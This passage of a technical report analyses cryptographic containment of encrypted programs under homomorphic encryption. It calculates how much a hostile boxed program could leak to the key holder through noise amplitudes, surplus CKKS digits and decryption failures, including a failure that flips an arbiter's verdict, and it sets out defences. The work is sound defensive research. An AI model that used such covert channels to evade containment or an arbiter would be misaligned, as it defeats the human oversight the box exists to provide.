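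Take the simplest case, in which each noise value has its own amplitude. The key holder sees X = A·G, where A is the amplitude and G is a random draw from a bell curve of width 1. The sign of X is useless, since G is equally likely to be positive or negative. Taking logarithms of the sizes gives

ln|X| = ln A + ln|G|.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so this is an ordinary channel in which the program sends ln A and the randomness adds an error, ln|G|, with a standard deviation of 1.11. Since e to the power 1.11 is about 3, the key holder can typically estimate the amplitude from a single noise value only to within a factor of three in either direction.

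Suppose the program again chooses ln A uniformly from the interval of length 11.09. The uncertainty of ln A is then log₂ 11.09 = 3.47 bits. The uncertainty of ln|G| is exactly ½·log₂(π·e^(1+γ)), or about 1.96 bits, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The difference is 1.51 bits.

This estimate is slightly low, because the sum ln A + ln|G| spreads beyond both ends of the line and therefore has more uncertainty than ln A alone. Numerical integration gives about 1.76 bits per noise value. A different mixture of amplitudes might carry more information, so the exact capacity may be higher.

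A CKKS ciphertext with N = 8,192 can carry about 9,600 bits in its noise. It has 4,096 slots, each holding a complex number, and the noise in the real and imaginary parts of a slot shares one amplitude. Two noise values make that amplitude easier to read, and the same calculation gives about 2.3 bits per slot. Multiplying 1.76 bits by 8,192 would give about 14,400 bits, which is too high because it treats the two amplitudes in each slot as if they could be set separately.

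The next table covers the cases in between, where the program divides the noise values into groups and sets one amplitude per group. The amplitude range is 2¹⁶ throughout, and the program chooses amplitudes evenly on the logarithmic scale.

| Separate amplitudes | Noise values for each amplitude | Bits per amplitude | Bits per ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,192 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 64 | 128 | 5.4 | 350 |
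| 1,024 | 8 | 3.4 | 3,500 |
| 4,096 (one per CKKS slot) | 2 | 2.3 | 9,600 |
| 8,192 | 1 | 1.8 | 14,400 |

A program can pass many more bits by sending thousands of weak signals with an error-correcting code than by repeating one strong signal thousands of times, provided that the fixed circuit lets it control the slots separately. To estimate how bad the leak could be, a box designer should therefore first count the independent amplitudes that reach the output, then consider how large each can get.

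The figure in the last row is still about ninety times below the limit of 1.29 million bits for someone who writes the noise directly. That person chooses each noise value exactly, so every doubling of the available range adds another bit per coefficient. The program controls only one factor in a product, and the other factor is random and unknown to everyone. It has to square its range of amplitudes to gain about one bit per signal, so the empty space in a BFV phase is of little use to it.

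### When the key holder knows more about the noise

The random factor protects the box only while the key holder doesn't know it. The key holder could learn it if their own computer encrypted the program and kept the random numbers it used. In the CKKS example, the errors of the two 1s differed by 3. A key holder who knows this and sees an error of about 150 can divide by 3 and conclude that u was 50.

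If u can be any whole number from 1 to 65,536 and the remaining errors are small enough, each slot carries 16 bits instead of 2.3. A ciphertext with 4,096 slots carries 65,536 bits, almost seven times as many as before. If all slots share one amplitude, the whole ciphertext carries 16 bits instead of 8.4.

Definitions of circuit privacy often assume an observer who knows this much. EdalatNejad and colleagues use a definition in which the observer has the secret key and the input ciphertexts, which together reveal the noise in every input. This suits a database search, where the client encrypts the query and so already has both. The operator of a box can encrypt the program on a separate machine and then delete the random numbers used, and the capacity figures above depend on the operator doing so.

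A program can partly get round this if the key holder receives several output ciphertexts. Suppose two outputs contain the same pair of encrypted 1s, whose errors differ by an unknown amount. By prior agreement, the program always sets u to 1,000 in the first output. If the key holder finds an error of about 3,000 in the first output and about 150 in the second, the second error is 20 times smaller, so its u must be 50. The key holder doesn't need the original encryption randomness, because the first output shows how large an error a known u produces.

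After that first ciphertext, the program could again send up to 16 bits per slot, minus the bits that the smaller errors obscure. The figures of 8.4 bits and 9,600 bits can therefore be added across output ciphertexts only if their errors are independent. If the circuit reuses the same encrypted zeros, the total can grow much faster.

The same problem arises when an operator encrypts a program once and then asks it many questions. The program's stored 1s keep the same errors from one run to the next, so an early run can calibrate all the later ones. Encrypting the program again before every run, with fresh randomness, prevents this. (Repeating a run with exactly the same ciphertexts is harmless in the standard schemes, because it only produces the same output again.)

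With fresh encryption, repeated runs help much less if the program sends the same signal every time. The key holder can combine all the noise values, but a hundred runs add only ½·log₂ 100 = 3.3 bits to the 8.4 bits from a single run. A program that sends a new part of a message each time gets 840 bits through in a hundred runs. It has to select the right part for each run, which it could do using a date or question number in its input.

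Repetition can also make a signal readable when it is too weak to read reliably from one ciphertext. Suppose the program can increase the noise by at most 1%, and does so to send a 1. The key holder's measurement has an error of about 0.8%, so the best guess from one ciphertext is right about 74% of the time, much like the 75/25 coin. With sixteen independent ciphertexts carrying the same bit, the best guess is right 99.5% of the time. So an operator who tests a few outputs and finds no obvious change in the noise has not ruled out a leak over a longer period.

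### Is the noise too small to matter?

The closest thing to a published capacity argument is an informal remark by EdalatNejad and colleagues. Their proof that the client learns nothing extra about the database requires circuit privacy, but Lattigo, the library they used, doesn't provide it, and they say SEAL doesn't either. They decided against adding a defence because of its overhead. They argue that practical attacks through the noise are limited because their functions are deep and complicated, which makes the noise hard to interpret, and because the server's private data are much larger than the amount of information the noise can hold.

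The paper doesn't calculate that capacity, but it contains enough figures for a rough check. One of its applications searches ChEMBL, a database of more than 2 million chemical compounds, and describes each compound with a 166-bit fingerprint. That makes about 332 million bits of private data.

The search uses larger ciphertexts, with N = 32,768, a modulus of 880 bits and a t of about 2²⁰. Judging by the sizes of the ciphertexts and public keys, about 704 bits of the modulus are in use. By the direct-write formula, the noise of one ciphertext then has room for at most

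(704 − 20) × 32,768 = 22.4 million bits.

When the client only wants to know whether the database contains a similar compound, the server returns one ciphertext. The database is about fifteen times larger than what the noise could hold, so the argument that the noise couldn't contain the whole database holds for this search.

The paper also describes a search that counts similar compounds. To keep the computation shallow, the server returns a separate result for every compound, in shuffled order, which takes about 62 ciphertexts. Their noise has room for up to 1.4 billion bits, four times the size of the database, so size alone doesn't rule out a leak of the whole database. This doesn't mean that the database leaks. An honest server doesn't write its data into the noise, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the data ends up there by accident.

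The more serious problem with the argument is that an attacker rarely needs the whole database. A chemical company might want to know only whether a competitor's new compound is in it, which is one bit, and the size of the database does not protect that bit.

The same applies to a boxed program, which can also choose what to send. A complex computation may scramble an accidental leak, but a program deliberately signaling to the key holder will choose a signal that is simple to read. With 8.4 bits, it could select one of more than 300 messages agreed on in advance with the key holder's side. Four such ciphertexts could identify one person among the 8 billion alive, and sixteen could deliver a 128-bit encryption key.

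## What can the low-order digits of an approximate result carry?

In CKKS, the scheme for approximate arithmetic, an encrypted program can write a message into the low-order digits of its answer. With fairly ordinary settings, one ciphertext could carry about 31 kB this way, far more than the program could send by changing the size of the noise. These digits are part of the normal decrypted output, so the key holder can read the message without the raw phase.

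### How CKKS stores numbers

*Homomorphic Encryption for Arithmetic of Approximate Numbers* (Cheon, Kim and colleagues, 2016) introduced CKKS, a scheme suited to data that are already inexact, such as measurements. In an exact scheme, deeper computations need a larger scaling factor to keep the message clear of the noise. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) explains that CKKS gives up this margin. This lets the evaluator compute for much longer before it needs to bootstrap.

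A CKKS plaintext is a polynomial with N whole-number coefficients, and it holds N/2 complex numbers in its slots. To encode a list of numbers z, the software finds the polynomial whose values at N/2 fixed points are those numbers. It then multiplies the coefficients by a scale Δ and rounds them. If φ stands for evaluating a polynomial at the fixed points, then

Encode(z) = round(Δ·φ⁻¹(z)) and Decode(a) = φ(a/Δ).

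Multiplying two polynomials multiplies their values at every point, which is why one operation acts on all the slots.

A toy version with N = 4 has two slots. Suppose they should hold 3 and 1. The polynomial 2 + 0.7071X − 0.7071X³ has these values at the two evaluation points, (1 + i)/√2 and its negative. With a scale of 1,000, the coefficients round to 2000, 707, 0 and −707. These decode to 2.99985 and 1.00015, so rounding alone introduces a small error.

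Encryption and computation add noise to the coefficients. If the noise is 3, −2, 1 and 4, the key holder gets 2003, 705, 1 and −703, which decode to

2.9986 + 0.0024i and 1.0074 − 0.0004i.

A result of 2.9986 could be a message of 3 with an error of −0.0014 or a message of 2.9986 with no error, and the number alone doesn't show which.

The imaginary parts are more revealing. Both inputs were real numbers, so 0.0024 and −0.0004 are pure noise, which a key holder can measure without knowing the exact answer. Software that returns only the real parts hides this noise, but the real parts still contain noise of their own.

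### Needed, surplus and noisy digits

Suppose a program computes a probability whose true value is 0.7310585786, and decryption returns 0.7310585921. If the application needs three decimal places, it uses the digits 731. The next four digits, 0585, are correct but unneeded, and the last three, 921, differ from the true value.

| Band | Digits in the example | What the program can do with them |
|---|---|---|
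| Needed | 0.731 | Choose the answer |
| Surplus: accurate but not needed | 0585 | Write any digits it likes |
| Noisy | 921 | Make the error larger or smaller |

The program can send the number 2718 by outputting 0.7312718. The application rounds this to 0.731 and works as before. The program can send 8000 by outputting 0.7308000, which also rounds to 0.731. The last four digits can therefore carry any of 10,000 messages, or 13.3 bits.

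The program computes a number under encryption, just as it computes the answer, and CKKS delivers that number accurately. The program needs no trick with encrypted zeros or unequal errors. An arbiter that accepts any answer correct to within 0.001 would accept all 10,000 versions.

The same calculation for a full ciphertext uses binary digits. Take N = 32,768, which gives 16,384 slots, and suppose each holds one real number. The numbers are accurate to 25 bits after the point, and the application needs 10, which is a precision of about 0.001. That leaves 15 surplus bits in each slot, and

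15 × 16,384 = 245,760 bits,

or about 31 kB. This is roughly 5,000 words of English text in a single ciphertext.

An accuracy of 25 bits is plausible. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) lists standard parameter sets with scales from 2³⁰ to 2⁵⁸. With a scale of 2⁵⁰, a number has 50 bits after the binary point, so the noise in the example could take up half of them.

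The calculation also assumes that the key holder can read the 25th bit reliably. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one eighth of that bit's value, the key holder will misread about one slot in 16,000, or about one per ciphertext. An error-correcting code with very little redundancy would fix these errors.

The next table shows how the result changes with the settings. All these figures are this report's own calculations and cover only the digits after the point.

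| Real numbers in the ciphertext | Accurate bits | Needed bits | Surplus bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 25 | 10 | 61,440 (8 kB) |
| 16,384 | 15 | 10 | 81,920 (10 kB) |
| 16,384 | 25 | 20 | 81,920 (10 kB) |
| 16,384 | 25 | 10 | 245,760 (31 kB) |
| 16,384, of which the application uses one | 25 | 10, in that slot only | 409,590 (51 kB) |

The last row describes a common situation, since many computations end in a single number. *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption*, in the documentation of the open-source FHE library OpenFHE, warns that the library's function for adding up slots can leave extra information in the slots that aren't meant to hold the result. It makes the application developer responsible for clearing those slots, for example by multiplying the ciphertext by a list of 0s and 1s. A box designer would have to do the same, or the program could use the other 16,383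 slots to pass data to the key holder.

If the encrypted program's data may include complex numbers, the program can also write to the imaginary parts when they are otherwise unused. This doubles the surplus to 491,520 bits whenever the key holder's software shows the imaginary parts. If the operator's software encodes only real numbers and the circuit never multiplies by i, the imaginary parts contain only noise.

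Whether a program can reach 245,760 bits depends on what the circuit lets it compute. The program has to replace the natural surplus digits of its answer with the message. If it only adds 0.0002133 to an answer of 0.7310585, the key holder sees 0.7312718 and can't extract the message without knowing the original answer. A program running on an encrypted general-purpose machine can round its answer first and then add the message. This may be harder for a neural network with a fixed structure, because rounding is not a simple combination of additions and multiplications. Where the right answer is a whole number, such as a category or a character of text, all the digits after the decimal point are available for the message without rounding.

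The noisy digits are much less useful to the program than the surplus digits, which it can use freely. By the earlier estimates for amplitude signalling, 16,384 real noise values could carry about 9 bits if they all share one amplitude, and about 29,000 bits if the program controls each amplitude separately. Both estimates assume the program can widen the noise by a factor of up to 2¹⁶, which in this example would leave only 9 accurate bits, one fewer than the application needs.

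Rounding the output to 10 bits before the key holder sees it would remove the surplus digits. Rounding is also worthwhile for a reason unrelated to hostile programs.

### How released digits can give away the key

Li and Micciancio showed that anyone who has a CKKS ciphertext and its full decrypted value may be able to work out the secret key. Decryption computes b − a·s, which equals m + e. Someone who knows b and m + e can subtract one from the other and get

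b − (m + e) = a·s (mod q).

The left side and every entry of a are known numbers, so this is the kind of linear equation in the key that the noise was supposed to prevent.

The toy ciphertexts from the introduction show how it works. One had a = (23, 41, 50), b = 44 and a phase of 35. An observer who learns the phase can compute 44 − 35 = 9 and conclude that

23s₁ + 41s₂ + 50s₃ = 9 (mod 64).

The other had a = (5, 60, 12), b = 31 and a phase of 14, which gives 5s₁ + 60s₂ + 12s₃ = 17. Solving enough such equations yields the key (1, 0, 1). A real CKKS ciphertext gives N equations, one for each coefficient, so a single released result can reveal the key.

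The observer sees the decoded slots instead of the phase, so Li and Micciancio encode the slots again. This recovers the phase exactly if the accumulated rounding errors stay below one half. They tested this on the libraries HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, after computing variances and approximations to the logistic and exponential functions. At most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs, and each run took between a few seconds and a minute, including the encrypted computation.

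The attack sometimes failed when the numbers were too large for ordinary double-precision arithmetic to preserve their last digits. With a scale of 2⁵⁰, for instance, some runs that computed a variance failed once the inputs reached about 64 in size. Li and Micciancio argue that a more elaborate method would still find the key in these cases, but they didn't implement it because it needs lattice computations that current software can't do.

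For example, hospitals might upload encrypted patient records to a shared service, where an investigator asks for a permitted statistic and receives the decrypted number. If the investigator also has the ciphertext it was decrypted from, that one number could expose the key and therefore every patient's record.

In a cryptographic box, the evaluator has the output ciphertext. If the key holder publishes the result with all its digits, the evaluator can compute the key. It could then decrypt the program, which would end the containment. Anyone else who had copied the ciphertexts could do the same.

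This leak exposes the key to outsiders rather than passing information from the program to the key holder, who already has the key. It would happen even with a harmless program. Li and Micciancio's security definition covers what an observer can learn about encrypted data or the key, but not circuit privacy. Fixing the key leak therefore doesn't show that the program can't send messages. A key holder who keeps the full result private avoids the key leak completely but still receives whatever the program wrote in the surplus digits.

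### What current libraries do

Li and Micciancio told the library developers about the attack before publishing it. In response, some developers warned users not to share decrypted results, while the HElib and PALISADE developers changed their libraries so that the attack no longer worked.

OpenFHE now adds random noise to decrypted CKKS results by default. According to its security notes, this can safely cover at least 128 decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and at least 10,000 in practice. Users can raise the limit by giving up precision. By the formula in the notes, changing the relevant setting from 1 to 7 raises the minimum from 128 to 512 and loses one bit of precision. Neither version is provably secure, according to the notes.

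OpenFHE has an optional noise-flooding mode that adds much more noise to provide provable security. Li, Micciancio and colleagues developed the underlying method in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*. According to the library text quoted in *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?*, the user has to run the whole computation twice, once to estimate the noise and once to get the result.

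The noise estimate can be too low. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered a key from OpenFHE with one shared decryption when the flooding was based on average noise instead of the worst case. This matters especially for a boxed program, because the noise in CKKS depends on the values in the computation. If the program could distinguish the estimation run from the real one, it could use small values in the first and large values in the second, so the added noise would be too small. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a worst-case bound would rule it out.

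Flooding also uses up precision quickly. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, used proof-checking software to verify that flooding protects an approximate scheme, apart from a loss of at most

√(qn)/(2γ).

The loss is the extra chance of success that released results give an attacker. Here q is the number of released decryptions, n is the number of coefficients in each, and γ is the width of the added noise divided by a bound on the existing error. The loss grows with the square root of q, whereas a cruder argument would make it grow in proportion to q. Lee and colleagues don't claim to have verified any particular CKKS system, since their proof assumes that the error never exceeds its bound.

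In the example with N = 32,768 and 25 accurate bits, adding noise 2¹⁵ times as wide as the error would fill all 15 surplus bits. By the formula, the loss would be about 0.3% for one decryption and 2.8% for a hundred. Reducing the loss below one in a billion for a single decryption would take noise about 2³⁶ times as wide as the error. That would overwhelm all 25 accurate bits, so the designer would need to choose a larger scale from the start.

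Users run into this limit in practice. In *Using NOISE_FLOODING_DECRYPT for CKKS in a multiparty setting*, a user reports an OpenFHE error in which the estimated noise took up about 61 bits and the flooding needed another 17, but the library allowed 56 in total.

Two papers from October 2026 take lighter approaches. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) presents software for joint medical statistics, built on OpenFHE, and leaves the noise-flooding mode off. *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) describes a way for several organizations to train a classifier together without any of them seeing it. It adds noise eight times as large as a fresh ciphertext's, which uses up about three bits. For comparison, Lee and colleagues' formula gives no guarantee at N = 32,768 unless the added noise is more than 90 times as wide as the error bound. Noise below that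 level doesn't mean an attack exists, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, and HE-OFT also restricts what it releases.

### Noise that failed to hide a neural network

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, September 2026) shows how designers can fail to protect a secret model when they rely on the noise already in the ciphertexts instead of adding more by flooding. The paper's main target is SAFHIRE, a system designed to let a client use a company's neural network without revealing the input to the company or the network's weights to the client.

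Running a whole neural network under FHE is slow, so SAFHIRE splits the work between the server and the client. For each layer, the server multiplies the client's encrypted data by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants. The client decrypts the result, replaces negative numbers with zero, then encrypts the new values and sends them back for the next layer. This is much faster, but the client sees the output of every layer.

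To protect the weights, the server shuffles the output numbers into a secret order. SAFHIRE's designers argued that encryption noise would blur each number and that shuffling would then strengthen the protection. They based this argument on differential privacy, a standard way to limit how much a result reveals about any one input.

The flaw is that the client can remove all of the noise by rounding. SAFHIRE uses TFHE, an exact scheme, and its output numbers are multiples of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Decryption is correct only if the noise stays below half a step, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes it.

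As an invented example of the attack, suppose the step is 0.25, the constants are zero, and one column of the weight matrix is 0.25, −0.5, 0.75. The client sends an input with a 1 in the matching position and 0s everywhere else, so the server's result is this column. After shuffling and noise, the client sees 0.71, 0.27, −0.46. Rounding gives 0.75, 0.25, −0.5. The client now knows every weight in the column, though not which output each belongs to.

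For a layer with d inputs, the client needs d such queries, plus one with all zeros to find the constants. Kim and Lee tried this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier with 21 such layers and about 270,000 weights. They recovered the sorted columns of every layer without error, using 5,712 queries. Drawing a new shuffle for every query didn't help, because sorting removes the shuffled order. They also found no errors in simulations on eight larger image networks and a vision transformer.

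Sorted columns are enough to identify a model, even though they don't reveal the full weight matrix. Kim and Lee used them to tell apart all 190 pairs among 20 separately trained copies of ResNet-20 and to trace 15 fine-tuned models back to the correct originals.

The differential-privacy argument fails for two reasons. It compares different inputs to the same model, but the question is whether a client can tell different models apart. It also requires enough noise to make neighbouring outputs hard to distinguish, but with noise below half a step their distributions don't overlap, so the statistical distance between them is 1, the maximum.

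Adding enough noise to hide the model also makes its results much less accurate. With noise up to 100 times the half-step limit, Kim and Lee still identified all 20 models, and ResNet-20's accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times the limit, they identified only one model, but accuracy dropped to 59.0%. A client can also repeat each query and average the answers, which reduces the effect of independent noise.

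Unlike a box, SAFHIRE's server runs an unencrypted model that isn't designed to send anything. A boxed program could get more past the same defence, because it can be designed to allow for the shuffle. If the 16,384 numbers from the earlier example were shuffled, the program could still send a message through its choice of values, since shuffling changes only their order. By this report's calculation, 15 surplus bits per number would then carry up to about 45,000 bits (nearly 6 kB) instead of 245,760, a reduction of more than four fifths.

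Kanpak and colleagues note that a user who receives numerical scores can reconstruct a simple linear classifier from d + 1 answers. HE-OFT therefore finds the highest score under encryption and returns only its label. With ten categories, a label carries at most 3.3 bits. But a boxed program that returned its label as a CKKS number would still have the surplus digits. It could return 3.0002718, which would give the key holder both category 3 and a message in the digits after the decimal point.

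## Can a program signal by making decryption fail?

A program can send almost no information by making decryption fail, provided that failures are as rare as the designer intended. At the failure rate that Zama now sets by default in its TFHE library, a program could send about 10⁻³⁵ bits through 8,192 output values. A failure can do more damage in a box with an arbiter, the encrypted check that decides whether the key holder may read an output, because the arbiter may approve one value while the key holder reads another.

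### Beyond the decoding boundary

In an exact scheme, decryption returns a neighbouring message once the noise passes the decoding boundary, q/(2t). In the toy scheme, for example, a noise of 9 turned a 2 into a 3. When a BFV ciphertext packs many numbers into slots, one wrong coefficient changes every slot, because each slot's value depends on all the coefficients.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the chance of failure depends only on the distance from zero to the boundary, measured in multiples of σ. By this report's calculation, a distance of 7.1σ gives a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, and 13.1σ gives 2⁻¹²⁸. Doubling σ raises a failure rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ to about 2⁻³⁴, and quadrupling it raises the rate to about one in 950.

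A key holder can recognize a failure from the decoded value only if they know what it should have been, as with a slot that should contain zero. The surrounding software may also report an error. *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*, by Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, describes how the FHE library HElib keeps a running bound on the noise and won't decrypt once that bound gets too large. This check shouldn't carry a signal from a boxed program, because HElib computes the bound without the key and the box's circuit is the same for every program. A check based on the actual noise could carry one.

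### Approving one value and releasing another

Without an arbiter, a program that may output any number from 0 to 3 gains nothing by turning a 2 into a 3 through a decryption failure, because it could output 3 directly.

An arbiter changes this. Suppose it approves only even numbers, and the program outputs 2 with noise 7. The phase is 39, which decodes to 2, so the arbiter approves the output. The box then multiplies the output by the encrypted verdict, which would turn a refused output into 0. If this step adds 2 to the noise, the phase becomes 41 and the key holder reads 3.

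The same thing can happen even if the output isn't changed after the check. TFHE rounds all the numbers in a ciphertext to a much smaller modulus before bootstrapping it, which adds an error. If the arbiter bootstraps its own copy of a ciphertext with phase 41, that error might lower the phase to 39. The arbiter then processes the value as a 2 and approves it, but the key holder decrypts the original and gets a 3.

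No published work seems to discuss this gap between approval and release, so the argument is this report's own. The program can't choose exactly how decryption fails, because it doesn't control the sign or exact size of the noise, so it would have difficulty turning an approved text into a particular forbidden one.

The arbiter's verdict is a more worrying target. It is a single bit, so one decryption failure could turn a "no" into a "yes" and release an entire output that the arbiter had refused. The risk depends on the failure rate and how many attempts the program gets. At a failure rate of 2⁻¹⁷, about one verdict in 131,000 would be wrong, while at 2⁻¹²⁸ a wrong verdict will never happen in practice.

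### Failures as a channel

The program might also encode bits in decryption failures. To send a 0, it keeps the noise low, and the key holder sees the expected value. To send a 1, it raises the noise, and the key holder sees a wrong value with probability d. A wrong value therefore means the program sent a 1, but a right value could mean either. This is a Z-channel, a channel in which only one of the two symbols can be misread.

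The capacity of a Z-channel, in bits per value, is

log₂(1 + d·(1 − d)^((1 − d)/d)).

For d = 1/2 this is log₂ 1.25, or 0.32 bits. For small d it is close to 0.53·d, and the program passes the most information by attempting a failure about 37% of the time. The table applies the formula to a ciphertext with 8,192 coefficients, and the results are the same for 8,192 separate TFHE outputs. These calculations are this report's own, and they assume that failures are independent, that the key holder knows every expected value, and that the program can choose separately whether to attempt a failure in each coefficient or output.

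| Chance of failure when the program tries | Bits per value | Bits per 8,192 values |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.32 | 2,600 |
| 2⁻¹⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.03 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2⁻¹²⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻³⁵ |

At a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, a box that released one such ciphertext every second would leak one bit in about eight years. At 2⁻¹²⁸, it would take more than 10²⁷ years. Whether the program controls each value or has to raise the noise in all of them together makes no difference at rates this low, because the chance of at least one failure is about 8,192·d in both cases.

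These small numbers hold only if d is the failure rate at the highest noise the program can cause. If a designer calculates a failure rate of 2⁻¹²⁸ for typical noise and the program can make the noise four times as wide, the last row becomes 4.6 bits. If the program can make it eight times as wide, one value in ten fails and the ciphertext carries about 450 bits. The published attacks on exact schemes show how far off an estimate of typical noise can be.

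### How attackers reached the boundary

Li and Micciancio, who found the key leak in CKKS, believed that exact schemes were immune to it. Their proof assumes that decryption almost never fails. In 2024, Cheon, Choe and colleagues pointed out in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes* that most fast implementations don't guarantee this, and used decryption failures to recover keys. They cite a failure rate of about 2⁻⁴⁰ for the default settings of Zama's library at the time, and about 2⁻¹⁷ for a related compiler.

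Their attack on BFV needs only addition. The attacker encrypts 0 and repeatedly doubles the ciphertext by adding it to itself. In the toy scheme, an encryption of 0 with a noise of 1 has a phase of 1. Four doublings raise the phase to 16, which the key holder decodes as 1 instead of 0 because the noise has grown into the message's place. Anyone who learns that answer has an exact equation in the secret key.

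Cheon and colleagues made decryption fail in OpenFHE by doubling a ciphertext 44 times. The library estimated the noise for the average case, which assumes that the two inputs of each addition have independent errors. Independent errors partly cancel, so adding two of them increases the typical error by a factor of only √2, whereas adding a ciphertext to itself doubles the error. After 44 doublings, the estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 2²², or about four million. The estimated probability of failure was around 2 to the power of minus 190 million, although decryption was practically certain to fail.

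In *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues identify the same weakness in average-case estimates for CKKS. The estimates assume independent inputs and fail when the inputs are correlated.

Checri and colleagues approached the boundary more gradually. They added an encryption of 0 to itself until decryption first failed, then used the number of copies to work out the size of the original noise. For example, if 5 copies still decrypt correctly and 6 don't, the noise is between a sixth and a fifth of the distance to the boundary. They recovered full keys from SEAL, OpenFHE, Lattigo and the original TFHE library, in anywhere from under a second to about 75 minutes. The attack failed on HElib because that library didn't decrypt the ciphertexts once they were overloaded with noise.

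TFHE's frequent bootstrapping makes failures harder to produce. Cheon and colleagues estimated that, at a failure rate of 2⁻⁴⁰, a single processor thread would take about 300 years to produce one. They simulated the failures instead and recovered the whole key from fewer than 256 of them.

Some attackers don't need to see any decrypted values. *vr2FHE* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks on TFHE and FHEW in which a malicious server alters a result slightly and waits to see whether the client asks for a new computation, as it might if an encrypted database returned the wrong number of rows. From the client's response, or lack of one, the server learns whether the alteration pushed the noise over the boundary. It then finds the exact noise by binary search.

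### What carries over to a box

These attacks don't transfer directly to an encrypted program. The attackers all want the secret key, which the key holder of a box already has. They also choose which operations to perform or tamper with ciphertexts, and an encrypted program can do neither if the evaluator is honest. The attacks do threaten the box from outside, since an evaluator who learned about decryption failures could use them to find the key and decrypt the program.

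In *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues regard the attacks on BFV and BGV as misuse of the libraries, because the attackers generated keys for one computation and then ran another. OpenFHE, which aims for a failure rate below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in these two schemes, would have chosen larger parameters if the attackers had declared the additions in advance. Alexandru and colleagues propose that users specify the circuit and the permitted inputs when they generate the keys.

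This suits a box, whose circuit is fixed and public. But a fixed circuit doesn't guarantee independent inputs if it runs a general-purpose machine. Suppose the circuit adds two numbers from encrypted memory, and the program chooses which two. It can choose the same memory cell twice. With the GSW-style selection described earlier, both selected copies keep the noise of the stored ciphertext, so the program has in effect added a ciphertext to itself. A designer who assumed independent inputs would underestimate the noise of the sum.

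Cheon and colleagues calculate a failure rate of about 2⁻⁴⁴ for a TFHE gate that receives the same ciphertext twice. Their formula gives about 2⁻⁶¹ for two independent ciphertexts, so repeating the input makes failure roughly 130,000 times as likely. A program could exploit this only if the circuit selects ciphertexts without bootstrapping them before the gate.

Long runs of such additions would also let the program compute on its own noise, in encrypted form and without the key. In the toy example, the noise was 1, and after the four doublings the ciphertext is a usable encryption of 1. The program could do this for many stored copies of the same number and output the copy whose noise best suited its message. That would remove much of the protection that comes from the program having no access to its noise. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it requires a circuit that allows many additions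 in a row without bootstrapping.

### Preventing failures, and hiding the rest

The main remedy is to choose parameters for the worst program instead of a typical one. The designer can still average over the random errors added during encryption, because the program doesn't choose them. But the designer has to assume the worst about the values the program computes and the memory cells it reads.

Checri and colleagues measured how reducing the failure rate affects BFV in OpenFHE. For circuits with four multiplications in a row, reducing it to 2⁻¹²⁸ required a modulus of 289 bits instead of 240 and increased the time per multiplication from 24.6 to 33.4 milliseconds. The largest slowdown was for nine multiplications in a row, where each took almost four times as long. Their margin is very cautious because it is meant to hold for any noise distribution. It puts the decryption boundary about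 2⁶⁴ standard deviations away, whereas Gaussian noise would need only 13.

In one reported test of TFHE, lowering the failure rate from 2⁻⁸⁰ to 2⁻¹²⁸ increased the time for one bootstrapping from 40 to 60 milliseconds. Bernard, Joye and colleagues (2025), in *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Schemes*, reached the lower rate without larger parameters by changing the rounding step before bootstrapping. A designer should still check the settings for the hardware in use, because an earlier version of Zama's documentation gave 2⁻¹²⁸ for ordinary processors but only 2⁻⁶⁴ for graphics cards.

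To close the approval gap, the evaluator should bootstrap the output before the arbiter checks it, then give the key holder that same refreshed ciphertext with no further operations. If bootstrapping changes the message, the arbiter will check the changed message. The refreshed noise is far from the boundary, so the arbiter and the key holder will almost certainly read the same value.

The box should also respond to every failure as it responds to a refusal. Alexandru and colleagues recommend returning nothing when the noise exceeds its bound, which limits the leak to one bit. If the key holder can distinguish "approved", "refused" and "error", a program that controls the outcome can send up to 1.58 bits instead of 1. Automatic reruns are risky because they give the program another attempt and show the evaluator that something went wrong. If reruns are necessary, the operator can schedule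 them in advance and do them whether or not the first run succeeded.

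## How much does rounding or truncation remove?

If a trusted device decrypts the output and rounds it, the program can send only the digits that the device releases. This rounding doesn't limit what the program can send to a key holder who can read the raw phase. Switching the ciphertext to a smaller modulus, or rounding the answer under encryption, also reduces what this key holder can receive, but both leave some noise. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations.

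### The k-bit limit

If a device decrypts a slot and releases one of 2ᵏ possible values, the slot carries at most k bits from the program to the key holder, whichever channels the program uses. This is because the mutual information between the program's secrets and the released value can't exceed that value's entropy, which is at most k bits. Further analysis by the key holder can't raise this limit, because processing a value can't add information about its source (the data-processing inequality).

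The k bits include the answer and anything that gets through in surplus digits, noise or decryption failures. Unlike the earlier capacity figures, this limit needs no assumptions about the noise. It holds even if the program has access to every error in its own ciphertexts, or if the key holder has learned from earlier runs how to read the noise.

In the CKKS example, a ciphertext held 16,384 real numbers, each accurate to 25 bits after the point, and the application needed 10. Suppose the numbers lie between −8 and 8, which takes another 4 bits before the point, including the sign. Cutting each number from 29 bits to 14 reduces the total from

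29 × 16,384 = 475,136 bits to 14 × 16,384 = 229,376 bits.

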